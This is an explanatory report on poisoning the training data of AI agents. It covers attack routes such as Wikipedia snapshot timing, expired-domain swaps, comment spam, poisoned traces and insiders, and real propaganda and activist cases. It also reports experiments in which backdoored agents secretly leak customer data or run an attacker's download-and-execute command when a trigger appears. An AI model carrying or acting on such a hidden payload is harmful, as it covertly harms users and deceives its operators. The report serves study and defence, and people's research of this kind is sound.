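# Training-data compromise as a threat to the models behind AI agents

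## What is training-data compromise, and how does it reach an agent's actions?

Training-data compromise is the deliberate corruption of the data a machine-learning model learns from. Its best-known form is data poisoning, in which an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. Attacks on spam filters and malware classifiers followed. In those systems, a successful attack usually produced a wrong label, such as spam marked as legitimate. The same kind of attack is more serious against an AI agent because the agent's outputs are actions, such as issuing a refund, deleting a file or messaging a stranger.

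### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Training adjusts its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that store what it has learned. An agent is a language model plus ordinary software called a harness. The harness gives the model a request and a list of tools. To use a tool, the model writes a call in an agreed format, for instance to look up an order. The harness runs the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer.

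The model doesn't access the database directly. It writes text, and the harness around it turns some of that text into actions. An attacker who uses corrupted training data to teach the model to write particular text in a particular situation can therefore make the agent take a harmful action, even if the harness has no bugs.

Developers train the model in stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented family of models, follows a typical order. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data: the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text that comes mostly from the web. Even the small command-line agents that Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, built for an experiment began with 100 billion tokens of it. Fine-tuning comes next, on much smaller and more carefully chosen data, and it has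 three common forms:

- In supervised fine-tuning the model imitates worked examples. For an agent these are traces, recorded sequences of what an agent observed and what it did next.
- In preference tuning the training procedure compares two responses to the same request and makes the better one more likely.
- In reinforcement learning the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, such as passing an automatic check that the task is complete.

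Different products often share the early stages of training. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the instruction-following and reasoning versions of Olmo 3 share all of pretraining and a first round of supervised fine-tuning. If someone planted a fault during those stages, both versions would inherit it. During deployment, when people use the agent, the model's weights normally stay fixed, and only the text it reads changes from one task to the next.

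### Poisoning, tampering and three different aims

An attacker can poison training data by publishing a web page in the hope that a crawler will collect it and a model will learn a false rule from it. An attacker can also tamper with a dataset that a developer has already assembled, by breaking into a server and editing it. Tampering is mostly a problem of ordinary data security, the subject of *AI Data Security*, guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released with the National Security Agency, the FBI and international partners. A third method is to corrupt the place where the data is collected. If a developer records an agent browsing websites, a hostile website can make the agent misbehave, and the developer then saves the misbehaviour as a training example.

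Attackers compromise training data for different reasons. An online shop, for example, might have a support agent that can look up orders, change delivery addresses, issue refunds and send web requests to outside services such as parcel carriers. A rival who only wants to ruin the agent would aim for general degradation, so that the agent mishandles orders of every kind. Early attackers did this to spam filters by padding junk mail with words from legitimate messages until the filters began to block good mail. NIST notes that developers can usually detect this kind of damage because it lowers their standard performance figures.

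A targeted bias is harder to notice. The shop's agent might refuse valid refunds on one manufacturer's goods and handle everything else correctly. Its average scores would barely change, although anyone who asked about that manufacturer could see the bias.

A backdoor is learned behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears. The attacker chooses the trigger, which can be a word, a string, a topic or a situation. The payload is what the attacker wants the model to do when the trigger appears. NIST credits the first backdoor poisoning attack to Gu and colleagues, who in 2017 added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels. The trained classifier then mislabelled any picture that carried the patch. With an agent, the payload can be a tool call or a terminal command, and Hu and colleagues call this an agentic backdoor.

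The distinction between a targeted bias and a backdoor is less clear than these definitions suggest. A trigger can be an odd string that the attacker inserts, but Hu and colleagues also tested triggers that occur naturally in the victim's ordinary work. A backdoor with such a trigger resembles a very narrow bias with a very harmful result.

### The shop's agent with a hidden rule

Suppose now that the shop's agent handles orders correctly but sends customer details to an outside address whenever a certain phrase appears in a tool's output. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, who planted backdoors much like this one in agents for simulated retail tasks, define the compromised agent by two cases:

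$$\pi_{\theta'}(o) = \begin{cases} \pi^{\dagger}_{\theta'}(o) & \text{if } t \in o \\ \pi^{\star}_{\theta'}(o) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The observation $o$ is everything the model has in front of it at that step: the customer's request, the shop's instructions, and the latest tool result. The policy $\pi$ maps an observation to a probability for each possible action. The subscript $\theta'$ denotes the model's weights after the attack and fine-tuning (plain $\theta$ would be the weights the developer started with). The trigger is $t$, and $t \in o$ means that the trigger occurs somewhere in the observation. The dagger marks the malicious policy, and the star marks the normal one, which does what the user asked.

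Both policies carry the same subscript because they are one network with one set of weights. A programmer who audits the harness won't find a rule like "if the phrase appears, leak", because the condition exists only as a pattern spread across the weights. The split into two cases is also a simplification. A real model gives the malicious action a high probability when the trigger is present and a low one when it is absent, and both probabilities have to be measured.

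Suppose a customer asks to change a delivery address. The agent calls the order-lookup tool, which returns the order record. A free-text field in that record contains the phrase, so $t \in o$ holds at that step. The agent's next action is a web request that sends the customer's name, address and order history to the attacker's server. The agent then changes the delivery address and truthfully tells the customer it has done so. At this stage, the attacker only had to get the phrase into the record, perhaps by typing it into the notes field of an order.

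The agent learned the rule by imitation. In a small share of its training traces, an observation containing the phrase was followed by the leaking action. Supervised fine-tuning made that action more likely after that observation, just as it made a polite confirmation more likely after a successful address change. The training procedure cannot distinguish behavior the developer intended from behavior the attacker inserted.

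### Why the same flaw does less in a chatbot

In a chat window with no tools, a model with those weights would write out its web request when a customer pasted in an order confirmation that happened to contain the phrase. Nothing would run the request, so the customer would just see a strange line of text containing details they already knew.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, lists five conditions that must all hold for a leak: access to a secret, an active trigger, authority to act, a permitted route out, and an adversary able to receive the data. The chatbot meets the trigger condition but few of the others. An attacker targeting a chatbot would choose a different payload, such as a false claim, a link to a fraudulent site or insecure code, and would depend on a person to believe, click or run it. A chatbot may still leak data,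 because some chat interfaces load remote addresses automatically, which Matsuoka counts as one of the channels through which data can escape.

Tools supply the missing conditions, and credentials determine how much an attacker can do with those tools. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber agencies write that the privileges assigned to an agent "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. In one of their scenarios, which involves a support agent similar to the shop's, an attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component, uses the agent's stale permissions to reach account-management functions, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. That attack doesn't involve poisoned training data, but a payload in the model's weights would have the same permissions. It would also act under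 the agent's own identity, which in another of the agencies' scenarios makes the audit logs look legitimate and delays discovery.

The shop's agent may also read a dozen tool outputs to settle one complaint. Any of them could contain the phrase, and often no human looks at what happens between them. One action can prepare for a later one. For example, the agent might change the contact address on an account and then request a password reset. If the shop blocks all web requests to unknown servers, this payload fails, but Boisvert and colleagues point out that an attacker could instead aim to delete data, change permissions or send the same details through an approved email connector.

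All of this extrapolates from laboratory findings to a plausible deployment. Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in any released model.

### Prompt injection and memory poisoning

An agent can leak customer details without any flaw in its training. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads while in use, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them. In memory poisoning, the attacker gets a harmful entry into the notes the agent keeps between sessions. In retrieval-store poisoning, the attacker gets harmful content into the documents that the harness searches for relevant passages. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), for example, uses the word "poisoning" both for corrupting the model in training and for corrupting an agent's memory in use, which can be confusing.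 Asking what the attacker altered, how long the change lasts and what removes it helps to tell these attacks apart.

| | What the attacker alters | How long it lasts | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data compromise | The model's weights, by way of its training data | As long as anyone runs those weights or a model derived from them | Replacing the model, and its derivatives, with a version known to be clean |
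| Memory or retrieval poisoning | Stored notes or documents | As long as the store keeps the entry | Rebuilding the store from records of known origin |
| Prompt injection | The text in the model's current input | Normally until the session ends | Clearing the input and isolating the email or page that carried the instructions |

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between the last two rows with an email that misstates a user's preference and asks the agent to forward outgoing invoices to a certain address. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, while an agent with memory may store the request as a standing preference and leak every invoice from then on, long after the email is no longer in its input. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares the effort required of the attacker, who has to get a prompt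 injection in front of the agent on every occasion but needs only one successful write to the long-term store to poison its memory.

Like an injection, a backdoor in the weights needs a trigger in the input each time it acts. But the trigger can be an innocent phrase with no instruction in it, since the instruction is already in the weights. Clearing all of the agent's notes and conversations does not remove the backdoor.

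One kind of attack can also turn into another. Memory poisoning often starts as a prompt injection that the agent saves to its memory. If an injection succeeds while a developer is recording traces for training, its effect can end up in the model's weights. Boisvert and colleagues found that, in the retail setting, an agent obeyed a given injection in 17% of tests before training on such traces and in 100% afterwards.

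An investigator at the shop could find the same log in all three cases, with a tool result coming in and a web request with customer data going out. Matsuoka points out that cases with identical tool records can need different evidence and repairs. A sensible first step would be to replay the same tool result with an empty memory, and then with a different model. If the leak still happens with an empty memory but not with the other model, the weights are suspect, although a clean model that is prone to following injected instructions would give the same pattern. Reading the tool result for hidden instructions helps to tell those two apart.

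### Attack success, task success and detection rates

Suppose testers give the shop's agent 200 requests, 100 with the phrase in a tool's output and 100 without it. If the agent leaks data in 90 of the first hundred, its attack success rate is 90%. If it completes 60 of the second hundred as the customer asked, its task success rate is 60%. Testers need to compare that 60% with a clean model's score. If a clean model also completes 60, the task success rate gives no sign of the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues call an attack stealthy when both rates are high.

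Attack success rates from different experiments are not always comparable. Boisvert and colleagues count the share of tasks in which the agent performs the malicious action. For their main figures, Hu and colleagues run each prompt 32 times and count a success if the payload appears at least once. They reason that a deployed agent encounters the trigger over many turns and users, and the attacker needs only one success. The two methods can give very different rates. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be $1 - 0.95^{32}$, or about 81%.

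Two further rates describe detectors. Say the shop's developer has 1,000 training traces, of which 20 are poisoned. The poison rate is then 2% of traces. It could be far lower as a share of tokens if the malicious action takes up one line of a long trace, so a poison rate needs a unit. A screening tool flags 15 of the 20 poisoned traces, a true positive rate of 75%, and 49 of the 980 clean ones, a false positive rate of 5%. More than three quarters of the 64 flagged traces are clean, because clean traces are so much more common than poisoned ones. If the developer deletes all the flagged traces, 5 poisoned traces remain among 936, and the poison rate falls from 2% to about 0.5%.

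## Where can an attacker reach the training data?

Someone had to get the poisoned traces into the shop agent's training set, but an attacker can also poison other kinds of training data. Developers take in outside material at nearly every stage of building an agent, and the access an attacker needs ranges from being able to comment on a blog to working for the developer.

### Web text

Anyone can try to add text to pretraining data by publishing a web page, but it is much harder to be sure that a model will learn from the page. A crawler has to fetch it, extraction software has to keep the right text, and the page has to pass filters that discard most of the web.

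Many developers train on Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, but volunteers often revert vandalism within minutes. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker could get around them. Developers train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, not on the live site. In 2022 the English snapshot began on the 1st and 20th of each month and went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. An attacker could therefore predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour, and edit the article just beforehand. The snapshot would keep the bad version even after volunteers reverted the edit on the live site.

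Carlini and colleagues used Wikipedia's public edit history to estimate, without editing any articles, that malicious edits timed just before a snapshot could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles. They concede that account bans and rate limits would keep a real attacker well below that. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. Wikipedia's editors could notice the malicious edits, but usually only after the snapshot is taken, so the researchers proposed delaying each snapshot's release and applying the editors' later corrections first.

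Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind the Olmo 3 models. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) asked whether an attacker could reach the rest of the web by posting comments on other people's sites. The attacker they considered owns no website and doesn't know which pages a developer will use. The researchers took pages from Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web, and replaced existing comments with planted ones of about 38 words, without posting anything on real sites. They then ran the altered pages through the published tools that prepared Dolma 3.

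The estimate multiplies three measured shares. Graf and colleagues detected comments on 3.4% of 181,857 sampled pages. Text extraction, which strips out menus and other clutter, kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Then came the filters: rules about length, repetition and symbols passed 28.8% of the pages, an English-language check passed 40.4% of what remained, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of that, which leaves 5.5%. Together:

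$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

An attempt on a random page therefore has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the corpus. Graf and colleagues set the attacker a target of 250 documents, the number that Souly and colleagues (2025) found sufficient to plant a backdoor during pretraining. Reaching it takes

$$\frac{250}{0.0013} \approx 190{,}000$$

pages. Most of those attempts end at once because the page has no comment section, so the attacker actually places only about 6,500 comments.

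The calculation understates the attacker's difficulty in some respects. It assumes that anyone can post on every page with comments, but in the paper's breakdown by platform, only about 23% of those pages let visitors post without an account. An attacker who kept to those would need to try roughly 840,000 pages. Moderators and spam filters, which can't be detected from a saved page, would raise that number further, as would pages the crawler doesn't revisit after the comment is posted. But an attacker who first searched for pages with open comment forms would waste far fewer attempts. The wording of the comments seems to matter less. Having a language model revise them over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, didn't significantly improve their survival.

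The filtering rates also come from a single pipeline, and the planted text was ordinary question-and-answer prose. A passage written to teach an agent a tool call might pass the filters at a higher or lower rate.

A site owner might notice one odd comment but would have no reason to connect it with thousands of others elsewhere. A company that hosts many comment sections is better placed to spot the connection. The developer could also strip comments out before training, or compare snapshots of a page from different months and treat newly added user text with suspicion. Graf and colleagues recommend both measures.

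Automated advertisements failed as a route into the training data, even though one buyer can use an exchange to place text on thousands of sites. They failed because Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, without running the page's scripts, and an automated ad appears only after a script in the reader's browser has held an auction for the space. Of more than a million ad slots that Graf and colleagues found in the archive, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none held a text ad. They then reloaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. Most of the slots filled, but 75.9% of them held a sealed frame from another site, whose contents aren't part of the page's own text. The few slots with readable text contained Google's automatic topic links or stray code. The test didn't cover sponsored articles or other ads that publishers place by hand.

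### Public datasets

Some datasets store links instead of the content itself. LAION-400M pairs about 400 million image links with captions, and each user downloads whatever the links return that day. Anyone can buy an expired domain and change what its links return. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or in a similar dataset, COYO-700M.

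To find out whether people still downloaded such old lists, the researchers bought expired domains that appeared in ten datasets and logged the requests, returning an error page each time. They counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. In a separate offline test, they swapped 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, and the trained model misclassified the chosen picture in 60% of cases.

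A user can detect a swapped image by comparing its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file, with the one the dataset's maintainer originally recorded. Six of the datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues warned their maintainers. But a strict hash check would have discarded 1.8 million of the 2.9 million images still online from one older dataset, mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded them, which changes the hash.

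When a dataset is distributed as a finished file, the attacker instead has to publish one that people choose to use or take over a maintainer's account. Checking the file against a hash reveals tampering only if the hash was made before the file was altered.

### Traces, preferences and the sites agents practise on

The attacker that Boisvert and colleagues describe gets into a fine-tuning set by posing as a supplier and selling or donating traces, a few of them poisoned. This attacker doesn't need the developer's weights or the rest of the dataset, but does need to know which tools the agent has and how it formats calls to them, because a call that the harness can't parse is useless. Agent frameworks generally publish those formats. Fine-tuning sets are small enough that the developer might read the traces and notice the poisoning, although the harmful step may be one ordinary-looking request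 among dozens.

To corrupt preference data, an attacker must be one of the raters who compare the model's responses, or control some of their accounts. The attacker can then favour the harmful response whenever the trigger appears. A developer who gives the same comparisons to several raters might notice one who keeps disagreeing with the others. Text filters are less likely to help. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran poisoned examples from a published preference-data backdoor through three pipelines for cleaning web text. The poisoned examples survived at rates within 6.4 percentage points of the rates for their clean originals.

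Many developers now have a strong "teacher" model browse sites and call tools, instead of paying people to record traces, and train a cheaper model on the recordings. For environment poisoning, the attacker only has to control a page, a tool's output or an online service that the teacher happens to encounter. Boisvert and colleagues note that the instructions can sit in parts of a page that human visitors never see. The developer could still find the odd action by reviewing the recordings, and the site's owner might notice the instructions if the attacker is someone else. The attacker's difficulty is getting the teacher to visit, and Boisvert and colleagues suggest that controlling a large pool of websites would solve it.

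### Downloaded models and insiders

A company that builds an agent often starts from a model someone else has released. An attacker can publish such a model with a backdoor already in it and wait for people to download it. Boisvert and colleagues assume that this attacker knows nothing about what each user will do with the model afterwards. The attacker needs the means to train a model worth downloading and enough of a reputation that people trust it. Users would struggle to notice the backdoor because they can see the weights but usually not the training data. A matching hash proves only that they have the file the publisher meant to release.

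An attack by an insider takes the least ingenuity. The insider only needs permission to edit the training data or to approve someone else's edit. Colleagues or anyone who checks the access logs might notice. Most defences against outsiders don't apply, because an insider can change the data before anyone computes a hash. Carlini and colleagues state that their proposals assume that maintainers are honest and that no insider has poisoned the index.

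### What has happened outside the laboratory

The largest known effort to feed text to language models is probably the Pravda network. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), it consists of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Members of the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, call the suspected tactic "LLM grooming" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. They infer the network's intent from its behaviour.

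Some of this text has reached the archives that developers train on. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found 37 English-language Pravda articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. It is unknown whether any model learned from them. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, but its training data ends in December 2023, before most of the articles existed.

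They did find older propaganda in it. The model completed a January 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, almost word for word when given its opening. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times before the cutoff. This is good evidence that state propaganda entered one model's training data, but much weaker evidence of poisoning, since RT had human readers to persuade and may not have had language models in mind.

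The same test failed on a site from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta's filters may have removed them, or the model may have been trained on them without memorising them. Pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms, load their articles by script, so most reached the archive without the article text. They failed for the same reason as Graf and colleagues' advertisements.

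Most reports of chatbots repeating Russian claims concern live retrieval, in which the chatbot searches the web and uses what it finds, without any change to its weights. How often they do so depends heavily on the questions. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers. A later audit in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* put 13 prompts to four chatbots and found disinformation in only 5% of answers, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2025).

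For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) chose topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated the contested claims in about 70% of answers, sometimes with a warning or a rebuttal. Some of the claims concerned events only weeks old, and the answers cited news reports the models had just found. A developer can at least block a site from live search. When GDI tried blocking 191 sites for Claude, they almost vanished from the search results, but the small test didn't show that Claude agreed with the claims any less often.

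Activists have also openly tried to poison training data. The people behind Poison Fountain, a service that Zhang and colleagues date to December 2025, write that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Website owners who join send AI crawlers to a feed of newly generated text and code with deliberate mistakes. Others run tarpits, which trap a crawler in an endless maze of machine-generated pages, mainly to waste its time.

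Zhang and colleagues looked for this protest material in Common Crawl and in FineWeb, a released pretraining dataset. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 14 Poison Fountain documents and 550 distinct pages from two tarpits, all from sites run by the tools' own developers. The one independent Poison Fountain site they checked wasn't in the archive. They also searched more than 443 million FineWeb documents and found only one tarpit page of fluent nonsense.

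Code may be a better route for the activists. Of the code that Zhang and colleagues collected from Poison Fountain, 93.6% passed a public filtering pipeline, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The code would still have to reach public repositories, but a tool called Slopinator already automates the uploading. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on this code, so its effect is unknown. With scattered errors, the activists would be aiming to degrade models generally, and such errors lack the consistent link between a trigger and an action that a backdoor needs. Futurism, citing a source of The Register, reported that Poison Fountain's members work for major US AI companies. If so, they may have the access that an insider attack requires, although Futurism doesn't report that anyone has used it.

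No one has documented an agent that took a different action because of poisoned training data in any of these cases. There is also little sign of deliberate tampering with public datasets or models, though few people have looked systematically. Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for domains that had new owners and had begun to serve different pictures, and the only real match belonged to a domain squatter showing advertisements. Matsuoka's review of released models also found no tampering, but it too relied on public evidence. Companies mostly keep their traces and preference data private, so both searches could easily have missed an attack on that data.

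## Can poisoned web text make a finished agent run an attacker's command?

A poisoned page that gets past the filters enters only the pretraining data. The developer then trains the model further on data the attacker hasn't tampered with, and any of those later stages could overwrite what the model learned from the page. Outsiders can't observe this in a commercial model, so the evidence comes from researchers who pretrain their own models on data they have poisoned and check what remains after the later stages. Hu and colleagues were the first to extend such a test to an agent. Their attack worked well on the largest model they trained, with about half a million poisoned documents, but failed in every run with 250, the number that had made headlines a year earlier.

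### Backdoors that survived in chatbots

The earlier experiments were on chatbots. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then put every model through supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning on clean data.

The researchers tried four attacks. Three used a trigger. The first made the model answer in gibberish, the second made it repeat its prompt, which might contain private instructions, and the third made it comply with harmful requests. The fourth attack had no trigger and biased the model towards one product or one false claim whenever a user asked for a certain comparison.

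The gibberish attack survived best. After all the clean training, some models still produced gibberish on 100% of triggered prompts, and without the trigger their text was as fluent as a clean model's. The attack survived even when only 0.001% of tokens were poisoned. The prompt-repeating and bias attacks survived at 0.1%, but the attack on harmful requests didn't. The trigger for that attack often made the models incoherent, without making their answers measurably less safe. Zhang and colleagues suspect their models were too weak to learn such a complicated response.

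All of these models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the experiment couldn't show whether an attacker needs to poison a certain share of the data or a certain number of documents. The difference matters because developers usually train larger models on more data. An attacker who needs 0.1% of a corpus has to write ten times as much poison when the corpus grows tenfold, but if a fixed number of documents is enough, the amount stays the same and a bigger crawl offers more places to put them.

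*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment designed to separate the two. The researchers pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for getting the most from a computing budget. The largest model's training data therefore contained over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest's. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger with random text into each corpus. They trained every combination three times and also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual data, for a total of 72 models.

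The researchers measured gibberish by perplexity, which is high when text is improbable and low when it is predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly damaged. The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The backdoor also appeared after training on roughly the same number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came in between.

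They also tested a different payload, teaching a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German at a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. But when they packed many poisoned examples into one batch (the group of examples processed before each weight update), the model needed more of them, perhaps because it needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the rule.

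Souly and colleagues poisoned models to produce gibberish but didn't put them through the later stages of training. In a side experiment, a short round of corrective fine-tuning removed almost all of a backdoor that made Pythia switch to German. The researchers also left open whether more complex payloads, such as backdoors in agents, would need more poisoned documents.

### Building a poisoned command-line agent

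Hu and colleagues studied that example by training three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The models used the architecture of Qwen3, a family of open models. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, of which at most 0.1% were poisoned.

All training after pretraining used clean data. Supervised fine-tuning used about 144,000 examples, nearly half about working in a terminal, where users type commands to a computer. Preference tuning used about 9,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model practised on 200 terminal tasks with automatic checks. The finished agent turned plain-English requests into commands for the computer to run.

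The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it immediately. The model only has to learn one fixed line of text, but the attacker can rewrite the script at any time, and so could switch a backdoor planted months earlier from stealing files to deleting them.

The attacker in this experiment can add documents to the corpus but can't choose where in training they appear. The attacker also doesn't know the model's design, the later training data or the chat template (the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply). Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of trigger and two ways of writing the poison.

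The rare trigger was a string of unusual characters that ordinary text doesn't contain. The attacker must place this string somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page or a support ticket. The ordinary trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name. People who work with that company's machines type such paths anyway, so the attacker needs no access to the agent after training.

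Some of the poisoned documents were transcripts in which a user's message contained the trigger and an assistant replied with the command. Others looked like ordinary technical writing and mentioned, as a fact about some computer system, that the command belongs with the trigger. A filter that looks for chat transcripts would miss the second kind because they contain no dialogue.

### What survived each stage

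The table gives the results at 0.1% poison for documents that stated the rule. In every column but the last, a prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. Each figure is the average of three training runs.

| Trigger | Model size | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning | Finished agent, single attempt |
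|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4B | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Ordinary | 1.7B | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary | 0.6B | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Rare | 4B | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Rare | 1.7B | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare | 0.6B | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor more visible. A freshly pretrained model doesn't know the chat template and rarely answers a request with any command. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to respond with commands, and it then produced the one it had learned in pretraining. Preference tuning changed almost nothing, and reinforcement learning lowered some of the rates slightly.

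Success rates varied widely between runs that differed only in their random starting point. For the 1.7B agent with the ordinary trigger, they ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The three 4B agents were more consistent, ranging from 87.9% to 96.7%, but straight after pretraining the same models had ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could easily have missed the backdoor.

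Without the trigger, the agents almost never produced the command. On a standard set of 300 terminal requests, the finished agents never did. When the rare trigger was removed from its test requests, they produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. Models trained without poisoned data never produced it, with or without a trigger. General benchmark scores did not reveal the poisoning either. After pretraining, the poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

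Hu and colleagues scored the text of the agent's reply, not its effect on a computer. That probably makes little difference, since a second language model classified 98.5% of the commands produced with the ordinary trigger, and 93.7% of those produced with the rare one, as commands that would have downloaded and run the script. The agents were simple. They answered each test request with one reply, whereas commercial agents work through much longer tasks. Even the 4B agents matched the reference command exactly on only 11.5% of the standard requests.

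### Why stating the rule worked better

Documents that demonstrated the behaviour were far less effective. With the ordinary trigger, they produced a success rate of 3.2% on the 4B agent given 32 attempts, and 0.1% given one. They had essentially no effect with the rare trigger at any model size.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a way of replying, which later training on clean conversations overwrites. A stated rule, they suggest, becomes more like background knowledge. Clean fine-tuning teaches the agent how to write commands but includes nothing that contradicts the rule, so the agent can still use it. This explanation fits their results, but they didn't test it directly. The rule-stating documents also came in a wider range of styles, which may account for some of the gap.

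The agents' learned behavior extended to paths that were not in the poison. In the main tests, every path with the company's name was new to the agents. After supervised fine-tuning, the attack on the 4B model succeeded on 92.0% of these prompts, compared with 92.2% for paths that had appeared in the poison.

The large gap between the ordinary and rare triggers is harder to interpret, because the two came with different kinds of request. The ordinary trigger appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is fairly natural. The rare trigger appeared in unrelated chores such as searching files or checking logs, and the researchers deliberately left out requests to download or install anything. Some of the difference between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from the requests rather than the triggers. The researchers also didn't test the poisoned agents on the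 same setup requests with a neutral path. The poison clearly taught the agents the attacker's address, since clean models never produced it, but it is less clear how much the company's name helped activate the poisoned behavior.

### One success in 32 attempts

For the 4B agent with the ordinary trigger, the conclusion is much the same whether we count 32 attempts or one. The agent produced the command in about half of single attempts, so a victim who made two or three such requests would probably be compromised.

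It matters more for the rare trigger, where the 4B agent's success rate falls from 10.5% to 1.8% in a single attempt. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance, the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.018)^{32} \approx 44\%.$$

The measured share was only 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated in a minority of prompts. Roughly one attempt in six worked on those prompts, while all 32 attempts failed on each of the others. An attacker therefore gains more from reaching many different requests than from having the agent retry one. Still, a single success is enough to take over a machine if nothing checks the command before it runs, so even a 1.8% success rate could make the attack worthwhile.

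### Do 250 documents suffice?

The figure of 250 documents comes from Souly and colleagues, and it spread quickly. In Fortune, Nolan (2025) reported that 250 bad documents could secretly give a language model a backdoor, and that a few malicious files could teach it harmful behaviour. Davies and Gal (2025), who co-wrote the paper, said the finding held "regardless of model size or training data volume". The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, limited its statement to "every model we tested". Anthropic, which also took part, was more cautious. It described the backdoors as simple and low-stakes and said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

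The best available test on agents is a set of extra runs by Hu and colleagues with fewer poisoned documents. Five of these runs used 250 documents that stated the rule, and the finished agents never produced the command. The five runs covered both triggers on the two smaller models and the ordinary trigger on the 4B model.

They also tried larger numbers with the rare trigger. The table shows how often the finished agent succeeded at least once in 32 attempts. Each figure comes from a single run, and the smaller models were trained on smaller corpora.

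| Poisoned documents | 0.6B model, 15 billion tokens | 1.7B model, 40 billion tokens | 4B model, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | not run |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not run | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| About 500,000 | not run | not run | 20.0% |

The last row matches the main experiment, in which poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the 4B model's tokens. That is about 500,000 documents, since 50,000 made up 0.01%. The 20.0% is the highest result from the three main runs and the lowest was 3.8%, so the drop to 1.4% may look steeper than it would on average.

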